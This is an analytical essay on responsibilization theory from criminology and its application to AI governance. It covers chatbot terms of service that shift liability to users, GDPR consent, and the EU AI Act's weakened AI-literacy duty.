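# Responsibilization and AI: How Consent, Literacy and Warnings Shift Risk to Users

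## What responsibilization means and where the idea came from

Responsibilization (responsibilisation in British spelling) means getting individuals or private bodies to accept and act on responsibility for a risk that the state or firms previously managed. The term comes from criminology and from a branch of social theory that builds on the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Scholars in the 1990s applied it early on to car locks, household insurance and residents watching their street. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because much of AI governance relies on users. People agree to terms before they use a chatbot, schools and employers teach them to use such systems sensibly, and they see reminders near the answers to check them. Writers have used the term in more than one way, and its meaning affects whether these practices count as responsibilization and, if so, whether anything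 is wrong with them.

### Governing through people's own choices

The theory starts with governmentality, Foucault's term for governing people by shaping how they govern themselves. Scholars also use the word for the study of this kind of governing. Foucault developed the idea in lectures in 1978 and 1979 and never published a book on it. In *Governing Liberal Societies*, Donzelot and Gordon (2008) describe it as the "conduct of conducts", meaning steering what people do through their autonomy, without coercing them.

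A government that wants fewer burglaries can put more police on the street. It can also teach householders to think of themselves as likely victims, publish advice on locks, and leave them to buy the locks. Householders who do so are choosing freely, and the government gets the behaviour it wanted without giving an order. Theorists call this governing at a distance, which means achieving public aims by prompting others to act rather than acting directly through state agencies.

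The best-known English formulation of the idea comes from the sociologists Nikolas Rose and Peter Miller (1992), who argued that power in liberal democracies is largely a matter of "making up" citizens "capable of bearing a kind of regulated freedom". On their account, personal autonomy is one of the instruments of political power, not its opposite. Free choices can still be real, but showing that a person chose freely does not settle whether someone else arranged the choice, or why. The philosopher Gordon Hull has since used Foucault in this way to examine online privacy.

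### Prudentialism

By the early 1990s, criminologists had noticed that authorities were treating crime less as wrongdoing by particular people and more as a risk spread over a population, much as an insurer treats fire. One explanation was that risk techniques spread because acting on the odds is more efficient than disciplining offenders one at a time. In *Risk, power and crime prevention*, the criminologist Pat O'Malley (1992) argued instead that the place and form of these techniques depend mostly on the political programmes that adopt them. The rise of neo-conservatism had cut back many risk-based programmes and expanded punishment and discipline, which would be hard to explain if efficiency alone determined which techniques were used.

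The argument matters because risk calculation can spread a burden or place it on individuals. A compulsory insurance fund uses risk calculations to share losses across everyone, while a leaflet on burglary rates uses similar calculations to show each household what to guard against. O'Malley calls the policy style behind the leaflet prudentialism, in which authorities expect individuals to foresee their own risks and insure against them.

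Prudence of this kind is older than the welfare state. In Rose's account, working people in the later nineteenth century were expected to be thrifty and to pay their contributions to a collector at the door. Twentieth-century social insurance took over much of this obligation but did not try to end the habit of thrift. Critics later said that social insurance had never provided the security it promised, cost too much and bred dependency, and the policies that followed returned the obligation to the individual. Rose (2000), in *Government and Control*, describes a state that prefers "steering and regulating rather than rowing and providing", and a citizen who must plan for the future and buy protection from pension providers, health insurers and security firms. In this description, insurance agents sell policies and also advise on local crime rates, marking property and recognising suspicious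 people, and anyone who neglects these precautions can expect to feel guilty if they are burgled.

Responsibilization is harsher on people who cannot or will not manage their own risks. Cauchie and Chantraine point out in *Use of Risk in the Government of Crime* that when assigning responsibility to people fails in this way, prudentialism calls for their "neutralization". Rose similarly distinguishes a majority who secure themselves from a remainder whom police, social workers and psychiatrists watch more closely. So a policy that addresses everyone as a competent manager of risk also creates a category of people who have failed to manage it.

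### Garland's responsibilization strategy

The criminologist David Garland came to the term "responsibilization" through a practical problem facing British governments. Garland (1996) begins *The Limits of the Sovereign State* by observing that high crime rates had become normal over the previous thirty years. People had come to treat crime like road traffic, as a constant danger to manage day by day. Advertisers of security locks could tell drivers that a car is stolen every minute and expect the claim to sound plausible.

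In its 1964 White Paper *The War Against Crime*, the government still assumed that better policing and better treatment of offenders would reduce crime. The Home Office's own research then undermined that confidence, and from the mid-1980s ministers and chief constables were saying openly that government agencies could not control crime by themselves. Governments could no longer deliver the security they had promised, but saying so plainly looked politically disastrous. Garland found that they responded in contradictory ways. Politicians made a show of toughness with longer sentences and new prisons, while officials worked on less visible adaptations, including responsibilization.

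The officials could draw on a body of theory that Garland calls the "criminologies of everyday life". In these theories, the typical offender is an ordinary opportunist who steals because the car is unlocked or the till is full of cash. If opportunity produces crime, the people best placed to prevent it are mostly outside the police and the courts, such as car designers, shop managers, operators of late buses, and homeowners.

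The strategy therefore begins with a search. Garland quotes researchers who in 1980 advised identifying those with "the competence to reduce criminal opportunities effectively", and then asking whether these people had a responsibility to act and whether anyone could enforce it. Persuasion follows, and its methods vary a good deal in force:

- Publicity campaigns, through mass advertising or leaflets to every household, try to create a sense of duty.
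- Experts advise and encourage citizens' groups.
- Partnerships bring public and private bodies into joint local projects. The government set up bodies such as Crime Concern and the Safer Cities schemes for this, and in 1986 a ministerial group to coordinate departments.
- Officials appeal to self-interest, for instance by showing city-centre firms data on how fear of crime affects their trade.
- Sometimes there is a threat of costs. One proposal was to make shops pay for prosecuting the people who stole from them, so that they would do more to prevent theft.

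Garland recognized that this was difficult. He cites the researchers Engstad and Evans, who thought a group was very unlikely to immediately accept a responsibility that somebody was shifting onto it. They blamed the failure of many crime-control efforts on the lack of any way to make sure groups accepted their new responsibilities.

### Neighbourhood Watch

In a Neighbourhood Watch scheme, residents agree to look out for one another's homes and report anything suspicious to the police. Such schemes fit the responsibilization strategy closely. Residents take on some of the watching people had come to expect from police patrols. The government provides encouragement and expert support, and it urged insurers to offer discounts in areas with a scheme. The police remain, with the added job of advising the groups. Officials treated the schemes as a model for others, including "cab watch" and "hospital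 watch".

In a note to the article, Garland remarks that political commitment to these schemes "far outruns their level of success in preventing crime". He relies on other researchers' work and gives no figures, so the remark cannot show that watching a street is useless. A scheme might also reassure residents even where it stops few burglaries, and reducing the fear of crime had by then become a policy aim of its own. But the remark does weaken the idea that governments adopted the schemes because the evidence favoured them, and in that respect it supports O'Malley's view that politics determines which technique is used.

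Rose adds that when some areas organise to secure themselves, the unprotected areas around them come to seem more dangerous. A measure can make sense for each group that adopts it and still leave the city as a whole more anxious.

### Two points that later users often drop

In recent writing the word often has a simpler meaning than it did in 1996. Suzanne Schneider, in an *Aeon* essay excerpted as *Why Governments Offload Risks to Individuals*, describes responsibilisation as thrusting more and more responsibility onto individuals. Garland explicitly denied that the strategy he described was a "simple off-loading of state functions". The British state kept its police, courts and prisons, all of which grew over the same period, and it took on new work coordinating, funding and informing the private bodies it had prompted to act. Where the strategy succeeds, he thought, central government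 ends up more powerful than before, even as the idea that the state is the public's main protector weakens. Counting agencies or budgets therefore won't show whether responsibilization has taken place.

The other omission is firms. Garland's list of those who must accept responsibility includes retailers, manufacturers, employers and town planners as well as parents and residents, and one of his examples is the government persuading car makers to build better security into their cars. Rose also extends the term to firms and communities. A lock built into the steering column protects every owner, including those who never read security advice, whereas a campaign urging drivers to be careful protects only those who hear it, remember it and can afford an extra lock. Making manufacturers responsible may therefore greatly reduce the precautions individuals need to take. Defining "responsibilization"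 as burdening individuals excludes this possibility.

### Objections to the theory

Critics could object that the concept fits anything. Governments always want citizens to behave in some ways and not others, so a determined theorist could find responsibilization in a road-safety poster or a cookery class. Peeters (2017), in *Manufacturing Responsibility*, adds to this problem by arguing that the term covers not only transfers from the state but also responsibilities that authorities construct where none existed. He includes conditions attached to welfare services, training for vulnerable citizens, and "choice engineering", which works on the unconscious triggers of decisions. This broader definition does suit new technologies, though, because often nobody managed the risk before and there was no responsibility to transfer.

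Defenders reply that they never offered a law of society. Garland, in *'Governmentality' and the Problem of Crime*, says that the governmentality literature contains no general thesis for criminologists to "apply" to crime control, only objects to study and lines of enquiry. O'Malley (2008) gives a more useful answer in *Neoliberalism and Risk in Criminology* by showing cases that do not fit, treating the individualising, "responsibilising" use of risk as one use among several. Some prison programmes, for example, assess prisoners' risks to provide therapy where therapy has reduced reoffending, so the assessment leads to a service rather than a warning that prisoners should look after themselves. Politicians from neo-conservatives to social democrats can use risk techniques, with very different results. This defence of the concept works only if the people using it are equally willing to say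 when a policy is *not* an example.

A second complaint is that describing how a strategy works does not explain why anyone adopted it, or why they did so at that time. Garland shares this worry. He finds the governmentality approach powerful for analysing the thinking and techniques behind a policy, but in *'Governmentality' and the Problem of Crime*, first published in 1997, he argues against some of its proponents that it needs sociology to make up for its limitations. He had already written in 1996 that a study of strategies must include the politics around them, since ministers kept interrupting slow preventive work with bursts of punishment. In his later book, *The Culture of Control*, he offers a causal explanation. Social change made crime harder to control and weakened confidence in welfare institutions, and a political bloc hostile to the welfare state then came to dominate. He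 suggests that without that political shift, the most likely outcome was incremental reform.

A related criticism is that this approach neglects resistance, which the theorists concede but defend as a choice. O'Malley (2008), in *Governmentality and Risk*, says that the approach concentrates overwhelmingly on plans and programmes and takes little interest in how widely people accept them. Rose does allow for refusal, writing that what people are required to give, "they are also empowered to refuse". But acknowledging that people can refuse is different from measuring how many do. A leaflet shows what householders were asked to do, but researchers still have to find out whether they bought the locks. Any claim that a policy has turned people into a new kind of self-managing citizen also needs evidence of how people responded.

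The last objection is moral. Some responsibility belongs with individuals, and a theory that treats every appeal to it as a technique of power can make ordinary prudence sound sinister. Schneider quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1948 that if individuals are to be free to choose, they must inevitably bear the risk attached to the choice. Hayek's argument has considerable force, because a state that absorbed the consequences of every decision would sooner or later try to supervise every decision, and most adults would rather take everyday precautions themselves.

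Hayek's principle, however, applies only to people who really can choose, and it is strongest when the risk falls on the chooser. Spruit, de Bruijne and Pieters (2020), in *Risk Personalization*, examine cases where the risk also falls on others. A person can consent to the processing of personal data, or choose a product after reading its risk label, but large-scale data processing and the combined effect of many purchases may carry risks for society as a whole. Individual responsibility is poorly suited to such uncertain, collective risks, however carefully each person decides. Encouraging people to be careful is also different from leaving them with the whole loss when care fails, and one can favour the first while rejecting the second, as many people do about health.

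### Four questions to put to each case

The following questions can be used to test for responsibilization in AI as well as in burglary. They are based on a reading of these writers' work as a whole, as none of the writers drew up such a test.

1. *Who has to act?* The answer may be an individual user, but it may also be an employer, a school or a manufacturer, and Garland's car makers are a reminder to look for them.

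2. *By what means?* A leaflet, a training course, a contract and a threat of costs all press on people differently. The means also affect what evidence would count, since a campaign can reach millions and change very little.

3. *Do they have the information, control and alternatives to do it?* This is where legitimate responsibility parts from the other kind. A driver who knows about car theft, has a working lock and can park elsewhere is in a fair position to take care. Take away any one of these and the demand becomes less reasonable, and if most of the harm would fall on third parties, even a well-informed choice may not be enough.

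4. *Do the duties of developers and the state fall, stay or grow?* For AI, the developers are the firms that build the systems. It is tempting to assume that when users take on more, everyone else does less, but in Garland's case the state took on more as well. The answer has to come from comparing what the law and the firms' own practice required before and after, including who pays when the user's precautions fail.

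## Consent: privacy notices and the terms of AI chatbots

Critics of online privacy rules argued against governing through users several years before AI chatbots existed. They objected to notice and consent, in which a firm discloses its practices and the user's agreement makes them permissible. The American legal scholar Daniel Solove calls the wider approach privacy self-management, because it protects privacy by having each person decide about each use of their data. Chatbot providers have kept notice and consent and added to it. Users who accept their terms agree to what the firm does with the conversation, and also agree to take responsibility for what the system writes.

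### Hull's "successful failure"

Self-management is the standard way to protect privacy online in the United States. *Successful failure* (Hull, 2015) gives three reasons to expect it to protect too little.

One problem with consent is that users can't know what they are agreeing to. Privacy policies are vague and firms can change them. The deeper problem, which clearer writing would not solve, is that firms discover new uses for data after collecting it. A Canadian retailer studied its credit-card holders and found that people who bought felt pads for their furniture were good credit risks. Researchers who analysed Facebook "likes" found that fans of Hello Kitty tended to score low on emotional stability. Users could not have considered this when they clicked "like", since possibly no one knew of the correlation at the time.

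People who know what they want also have trouble getting it. Hull cites a 2008 estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that each web user would need about 244 hours a year to read, just once, the privacy policy of every site they visited. That is more than six working weeks, not counting time to compare policies. He also cites a 2011 study of Columbia University students in which 93.8% had revealed something on Facebook that they wanted hidden and 84.6% were hiding something they wanted to share, so the settings seem to have been confusing. These figures describe the web at the time, and the Facebook ones come from students at a single university.

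The remaining reason is that refusing often means giving up too much. By 2015 many students relied on Facebook to keep up with friends they also saw in person. Refusing can also become harder as other people accept. Hull borrows an example from the legal scholar Scott Peppet, in which a car insurer offers a discount to drivers who let it track them. The best drivers accept first. Slightly worse drivers then accept so that the insurer won't class them with the bad ones, and eventually refusing looks like an admission of bad driving. Drivers can then no longer keep their driving private without paying more, even though no one forced them to accept tracking.

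Hull argues that the arrangement survives, despite working so badly, because it succeeds in teaching people to see privacy as a personal possession to trade for a service. Every click presents privacy this way, and presents a bad outcome as a trade that the user managed poorly. With repetition this comes to seem normal, and people lose sight of what privacy does for everyone, such as letting patients speak openly to doctors. Hull describes much the same thing as responsibilization, though he does not use the word.

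Hull's claim that the arrangement fails is better supported than his claim that it succeeds. Measurements support the first, but he infers the second from the way the arrangement addresses people. Some of his own material counts against the second claim. Teenagers deactivated their accounts when particular people were likely to be looking, students removed their names from photographs after a night out, and public anger made Facebook withdraw its Beacon feature. People who had learned to treat privacy as something minor to trade away would be unlikely to go to this trouble. Hull calls this behaviour resistance, and says that the official account hides it by treating whatever people do as what they prefer. That seems right about how firms interpret behaviour, but it leaves open whether clicking to consent has changed anyone's idea of privacy.

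### Consent under the GDPR

Tobias Matzner and colleagues (2016), in *Do-It-Yourself Data Protection*, apply the word "responsibilization" to data protection. Like Peeters, they use it to cover tasks that nobody had previously recognized as a responsibility. This matters here because no agency ever guarded people's browsing records. They think the state should be responsible for providing citizens with data protection.

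The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is a good test of the charge. Its preamble states that people should control their own personal data, and consent is one of the main legal grounds on which a firm can process it. To make consent meaningful, the regulation requires that people give it freely, for a specific purpose and with the relevant information. If a firm offers a service only to those who also agree to processing that the service does not need, their consent is presumed not to be free. This addresses Hull's point about refusal, at least on paper.

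A firm's duties do not end when the user agrees, and they apply whether or not the user has read anything. The firm must collect no more data than its purpose requires, keep the data secure, build protection into its systems, assess serious risks beforehand and be able to show that it has done all this. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Even if users have ticked a box to agree, a firm cannot use their data to discriminate unlawfully.

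A law can ask for consent without making people solely responsible for protecting themselves. The GDPR gave users more decisions and firms more obligations, much as the British state in Garland's account took on new work while it recruited householders. But Bert-Jaap Koops, a legal scholar whom Hull cites, argued in 2014 that the draft regulation relied too heavily on consent.

Some consent is also worth keeping, because a firm or regulator that protects people without asking them has to guess what they want, and people differ. A health app's inferences may be welcome to one person and intolerable to another. But asking everyone about everything would bring back the 244 hours of reading. Consent is easiest to defend for the few choices on which people disagree, on top of minimum protections that nobody has to choose.

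### What chatbot users agree to

Several groups had studied the legal documents of generative AI services by 2025. Lilian Edwards and colleagues read the terms of 13 providers and found that users unconditionally bore the risks of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content. They thought providers presented themselves as neutral platforms for other people's material, even though their own models produce it. Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and colleagues examined six American developers' privacy policies and found that firms may train models on what people disclose in chats, including health data.

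In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the whole contract from the position of a consumer in the EU. They archived the terms of six services (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat) as they stood on 6 November 2025, 21 documents in all. Two annotators worked through each service's terms with a codebook of 59 questions. In 57 cases only one annotator recorded an answer, and in 29 the two gave different answers. A colleague with experience of legal terms reviewed the documents with them and settled all of these cases.

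The six providers' terms were similar on the main points. None described the service in any detail or gave any assurance of accuracy, performance or stability, and paying customers got the same terms as everyone else. All of them made the user solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the provider's rules, and liable if a third party complained. Users who broke the rules could lose their accounts. Every provider but Google also banned "jailbreaking", meaning tricks to get round a model's restrictions, and reverse engineering, which left users responsible for the outputs of a system they were not allowed to take apart to understand.

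Pandit and colleagues call these responsibilities unworkable. Users control only their request, but the output also depends on the model, its training data and hidden instructions that the provider adds to each request. Their finding that providers give no guidance applies only to the contracts, since they excluded help pages and other documents outside the terms.

Users do have some control, though, and it is sometimes decisive. When people used the chatbot Grok to produce sexual images of children, the social network X, which offers Grok to its users, maintained that only users were responsible for outputs. Anyone who asks for such an image is plainly to blame, but X was wrong to hold only users responsible, because the companies behind Grok could also decide whether it would produce one.

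*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) covers a larger sample. Newman and Sawicki, two American law professors, started from a venture-capital firm's list of the most visited AI sites and a law firm's list of products its clients were following. They collected terms for 100 products between January and May 2025 and kept 86, dropping those that relied on private contracts or raised different copyright questions. At least two research assistants coded each set of terms, and the professors reviewed the results.

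| Provision in the terms | Share of 86 products |
|---|---|
| Provider excludes or limits warranties | 97.7% |
| Provider rules out some categories of damages | 96.5% |
| User must indemnify the provider, i.e. cover its losses | 87.2% |
| Provider disclaims liability for negligence | 84.9% |
| Provider caps or fixes the damages it would pay | 83.7% |
| User's claims go to arbitration instead of court | 54.7% |
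| User gives up the right to join a class action | 51.2% |
| User owns any copyright in the outputs | 66.3% |
| Provider indemnifies the user if outputs infringe copyright | 2.3% |

Newman and Sawicki found some terms more favorable to users than they had expected. They had worried that providers would claim the copyright in their systems' output, but very few did. Arbitration clauses and class-action waivers were less common than in an earlier survey of online terms generally, where about two-thirds of firms had them. Of the 47 products that required arbitration, 36 still let some disputes go to court, most often small-claims court. Only one expressly made the user pay the costs of a dispute.

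Giving users ownership of an AI tool's output also makes it easier to argue that they are responsible for its faults. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), which examines the terms of AI coding tools, found that several providers give users the rights in an output while making them responsible for its use. GitHub, for instance, requires users of its Copilot assistant to ensure that the code it suggests does not break the law or infringe anyone's rights.

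The percentages give every product equal weight, so an obscure image tool counts as much as ChatGPT. They are also based on what firms wrote, which may differ a good deal from what firms would do in a dispute.

### Ten drawings and a bill for $300,000

The indemnity clause is the least familiar of these provisions and could be the most expensive. Suppose a woman asks an image generator for ten drawings for her recipe blog, and each closely resembles a different drawing by the same professional illustrator. She has never seen the originals. The illustrator sues the provider. American copyright law does not require intent to infringe, and damages can reach $30,000 per work even for innocent infringement, so a jury could award $300,000. But the woman promised in the terms that her use would infringe nobody's rights and agreed to cover the provider's losses if it did, so the provider could then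 ask her for the $300,000.

She could not have detected the defect, because the drawings looked fine and she didn't know what the provider had trained its model on. An image search might have caught a famous picture but probably not an obscure one. If the generator had instead caused *her* a loss of $300,000, a typical damages cap would have limited her claim to about $100.

The sum comes from a hypothetical case in Newman and Sawicki, who concede that a provider would have little commercial interest in bankrupting its own customers. But they point out that the American recording industry sued individual file-sharers in the 2000s. Copyright claims could also bankrupt a provider, and the trustee collecting money for its creditors would not need to keep customers happy.

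A chatbot's output can be defamatory as well as infringe copyright. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) considers a model that systematically defames a public figure in its answers. If users are responsible for outputs, people who merely asked a question would be liable for the defamation, which the paper calls absurd.

### The case for making operators answer

Chen (2026) argues in *Operational Responsibility in AI Governance* that AI is an instrument, and that the human operator, rather than the developer, should remain responsible for its outputs. Chen draws on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and on agency law, which covers when one party is responsible for another's acts. In Chen's view, clear lines of responsibility would help public trust, keep a human answerable for every decision made with AI, and counter imbalances of power by making whoever uses AI bear the consequences.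 Developers would keep some obligations, but the scheme centres on the decision to deploy a system.

This is persuasive for a bank that screens loan applications or a lawyer who files a brief. The bank chose to use the system, can test it on past cases, profits from it and could have employed people instead. Letting it blame the developer would leave the rejected applicant to pursue a distant software firm. The same goes for a company that uses a chatbot to deal with customers. The Guardian's *AI and Liability* (2026), an opinion essay, argues that such a company should stand by what its agents, human or AI, tell people.

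The recipe blogger, by contrast, can't test the model or negotiate the contract, but she can decide what to ask for and what to publish, and she should answer for those decisions. Responsibility is divided this way even for ordinary instruments, with drivers answering for speeding and manufacturers for faulty brakes. Chen's point about power is also reversed in her case. Operator liability restrains the stronger party when the operator is a bank and the injured person is an applicant, but it protects the stronger party when the operator is a member of the public and the other party built the model.

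In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, who decide invented cases, many participants blamed the AI system itself. When the researchers removed the system from the list of those who could be at fault, participants often blamed the victim or the person using the AI instead. Calling AI a mere instrument similarly excludes it from blame, and people may then blame whoever is closest to the harm, whether or not that person could have prevented it.

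### Clauses that may have no legal force

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. The illustrator never accepted the image generator's terms and can sue the provider regardless of those terms, which is why the provider wants an indemnity. One court has already refused to let a provider shift responsibility to its users. According to Envisioning's *AI output liability* (2026), a glossary entry, a German regional court held Google directly liable for defamatory text in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The court reasoned that a summary so unreliable that users must check every source defeats its purpose.

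Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, an unfair term does not bind the consumer. A term is unfair if it goes against good faith and causes a significant imbalance in rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. The directive's examples of terms that may be unfair include limiting consumers' rights when a service performs inadequately and letting the supplier alter the service without a valid reason. Pandit and colleagues see close matches for both in the chatbot terms. They judge only one clause unfair outright, DeepSeek's statement that only Chinese law applies, wherever the user lives. They want consumer authorities to investigate, and a court could disagree with their readings.

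American users have less protection because US courts generally enforce terms that people accept with a click, including waivers of negligence claims. Some state courts might refuse to enforce the broadest indemnities as unconscionable (grossly unfair), but Newman and Sawicki think legislation is probably needed.

A void clause can still affect what people do, because most people don't know that it is void. California has refused to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor since 1872, yet employers there kept writing them into contracts, and research finds that such unenforceable agreements still deter workers from moving to competitors. In another study, showing people unenforceable terms made them more likely to believe that the terms were valid. Clearer notices could therefore lead more users to believe that void terms bind them. Many chatbot providers add that a restriction applies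 only as far as the law allows, which leaves users to find out what the law allows. Someone who gives up a valid claim after reading such a clause has been governed in Foucault's sense, through a belief about what they are owed.

### The four questions applied to consent

The responsibility to act falls mostly on individual users, including people trying a free tool at home. A firm assigns it to them, whereas in Garland's account a government did. The state's role is to decide whether its courts will enforce that assignment.

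Chatbot terms shift risk to users through a contract that almost nobody reads. Newman and Sawicki cite a large study in which 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the terms. The publicity campaigns Garland describes had to reach people to work, but a contract can shift risk to someone who has never looked at it. Because so few people read the terms, they are a poor way to teach users to be prudent, and the participants in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey, do not seem to have learned this. Asked who should address the potential harms, 11.6% gave end users a role, 29.5% wanted a shared effort, and many thought AI companies the most responsible because they had built the systems. This is a problem for extending Hull's thesis to chatbots, because the terms may shift liability without persuading users that it belongs to them.

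Users control what they ask for and what they do with the answer, so it is fair to hold them responsible for deliberate misuse. However, they lack the information to detect a copied drawing or an invented accusation. They also have few alternatives. Adobe's image generator Firefly was one of only two products in the American sample whose provider promised, in certain circumstances, to cover users for infringing outputs. Switching between the six big chatbots would not have changed who was responsible for their outputs.

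Whether a chatbot's terms reduce the developer's duties depends on the jurisdiction. When an American court enforces the terms, the provider owes less than ordinary negligence and warranty law would have required, so responsibility shifts to the user. In the EU, the GDPR and consumer law impose duties on the firm that users cannot waive by accepting the terms, but somebody has to enforce those duties. Contracts can also hinder enforcement. As of November 2025, Mistral's terms barred customers, including ordinary consumers, from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required them to.

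## AI literacy: the European training duty and school frameworks

AI literacy means the knowledge and skills people need to use AI systems with an understanding of their limits and risks. Chatbot terms make users responsible for answers they often cannot judge, and advocates of AI literacy hope to improve their judgement. Teaching AI literacy is harder to criticise as responsibilization, because people benefit from learning something useful. Whether the criticism holds depends on who has to provide the teaching and whether the people taught can act on it. The European Union's two main schemes differ on both points. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires organisations to attend to their own staff's skills, while a framework for schools describes what children should learn.

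### Who owes what under Article 4

Article 4 of the AI Act binds providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and a deployer uses one professionally. If a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants, the retailer is the deployer and the software firm is the provider. Each must take measures on the AI literacy of its staff and of others who operate or use AI systems on its behalf. It must consider what these people already know, where they will use the system and on whom. The retailer's recruiters might need to learn how a ranking can disadvantage some applicants.

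The duty extends beyond employees. According to the law firm Linklaters, the Commission includes people "broadly under the organisational remit", such as contractors and service providers, and clients may need training too. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers on the original article, warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough.

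Article 4 places no duty on consumers, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at home has no legal duty to understand how it works, and nobody has a duty to train them. The Act's definition of AI literacy mentions people affected by AI systems, but Article 4 does not require anyone to teach them. A rejected job applicant, for example, benefits only if the recruiter's training leads to a better decision.

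The critique of responsibilization only partly fits Article 4. Critics usually object that a powerful body has passed a risk to a weaker one, whereas Article 4 makes employers spend time and money on training their staff. It is closer to the British government pressing car makers to fit better locks. Training could still be used against staff, because an employer with good training records can more easily claim, after a recruiter makes a mistake, that the recruiter had been taught to avoid it. Article 4 does not make employees liable, but it does not rule out that argument.

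### How the duty became weaker

Article 4 began to apply on 2 February 2025. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed relieving organisations of the duty, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, broadly accepted this, but Parliament did not.

| Version of Article 4 | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
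| AI Act, 2024 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level |
| Council position, March 2026 | Commission and member states | Encourage the same measures, with non-binding common objectives |
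| Parliament position, March 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the improvement of AI literacy, without guaranteeing anyone's level |
| Final text, July 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy, without guaranteeing anyone's level |

The negotiators reached a deal in early May 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the result to Parliament's refusal to drop the duty and notes that the final article repeats Parliament's wording almost exactly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later.

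The training duty is therefore an obligation of means, a legal duty to take suitable steps rather than to reach a given result. The law firm Lewis Silkin advises organisations to document their training and awareness programmes, but not to certify each person's competence.

The change is easy to exaggerate. The 2024 text already qualified the duty with "to their best extent", so employers never had to guarantee that every recruiter understood the software. Organisations no longer face the standard of a "sufficient level", which an inspector could have used to call a half-hour video inadequate. The new wording makes that harder, though an inspector could still ask whether the video suited the staff and the system. Nobody will learn how strictly national authorities would have applied the old standard. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, they were due to start enforcing the duty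 on 3 August 2026, a week after the weaker version replaced it.

The regulation's preamble justifies the change by stating that stringent duties would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller ones, and that literacy should be a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". The concern about smaller organisations is reasonable, since a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter has little need for a training department. But the original article already let organisations adapt their measures to the context. The Commission could have published examples of sufficient measures for such a business, as the final article now requires, without first proposing to remove the duty.

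Under the November proposal, officials would have governed at a distance in two stages, by encouraging firms to encourage their staff. The proposed methods were training opportunities, information and the exchange of good practice, much like those the Home Office used to promote crime prevention. Officials would have had no way to make firms accept the task, which is the weakness Engstad and Evans saw in the Home Office's campaigns.

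Parliament also wanted to support the public. The European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the negotiators' side-by-side comparison of the drafts, includes a clause under which the Commission and member states would "encourage and support AI literacy in society and among the general population". The negotiators left this clause out of Article 4. The final text requires public authorities to help organisations meet their duty, and a European board to recommend common objectives. The state has taken on new work, as in Garland's account, but Article 4 directs that work at organisations and does nothing for the person asking about a rash, who has no employer to provide a course.

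### The delay for high-risk systems

The same regulation postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including requirements on risk management, accuracy and human oversight. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. For stand-alone systems like the retailer's ranking software, the requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by safety law, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

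Critics can fairly object to the combined effect of the two changes. The retailer must do something about its recruiters' literacy now, but the AI Act's requirements for the software itself do not apply until December 2027. Until then, recruiters will have to look out for faults that the software firm has no duty under the Act to prevent. The delay also covers the Act's more demanding rule on training, which requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

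Ericson, Carli and colleagues argue more broadly in *AI Policy for Whom?* that the AI Act and similar policies assume a rational, self-sufficient individual, and so "legitimize a regulatory model where corporations self-regulate and responsibility is individualized". This description fits their main example, consent to data processing, fairly well. It fits Article 4 less well, because that duty falls on organisations.

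The timing also counts against a simple transfer of responsibility from developers to users. In that case, legislators should have strengthened the literacy duty while delaying the duties on systems, but they weakened both. Lighter regulation of business explains this better than responsibilization does. The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and a developer can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard. Even if that reason is sound, users bear the risk in the meantime.

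The regulation also gave providers more responsibility in one area, through a ban from 2 December 2026 on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and those where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The preamble suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. X had argued that only users were responsible for what Grok produced. Providers cannot rely on that argument under the ban, though people who deliberately use a system professionally to make such images also violate it.

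### What the school framework contains

Article 4 has no equivalent for school pupils. On 18 June 2026 the Commission and the OECD presented an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary education, following a draft in May 2025. It gives teachers and ministries a common reference, with classroom examples, and covers four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. The OECD's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* defines the aim as helping learners understand how AI systems work, evaluate their outputs critically and use them ethically and creatively.

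Much of this is ordinary education. Schleicher (2025), in *New AI Literacy Framework to Equip Youth in an Age of AI*, suggests using statistics to teach how AI models work and discussing the reliability of sources in history lessons. Schleicher, the OECD's director of education, also says the framework will be the basis for the first assessment of AI literacy in PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds, due in 2029. Governments care about their PISA results, so the test could influence what schools teach even without a mandate. Because it will measure pupils' abilities, it will be a poor guide to the quality of the AI products in their classrooms.

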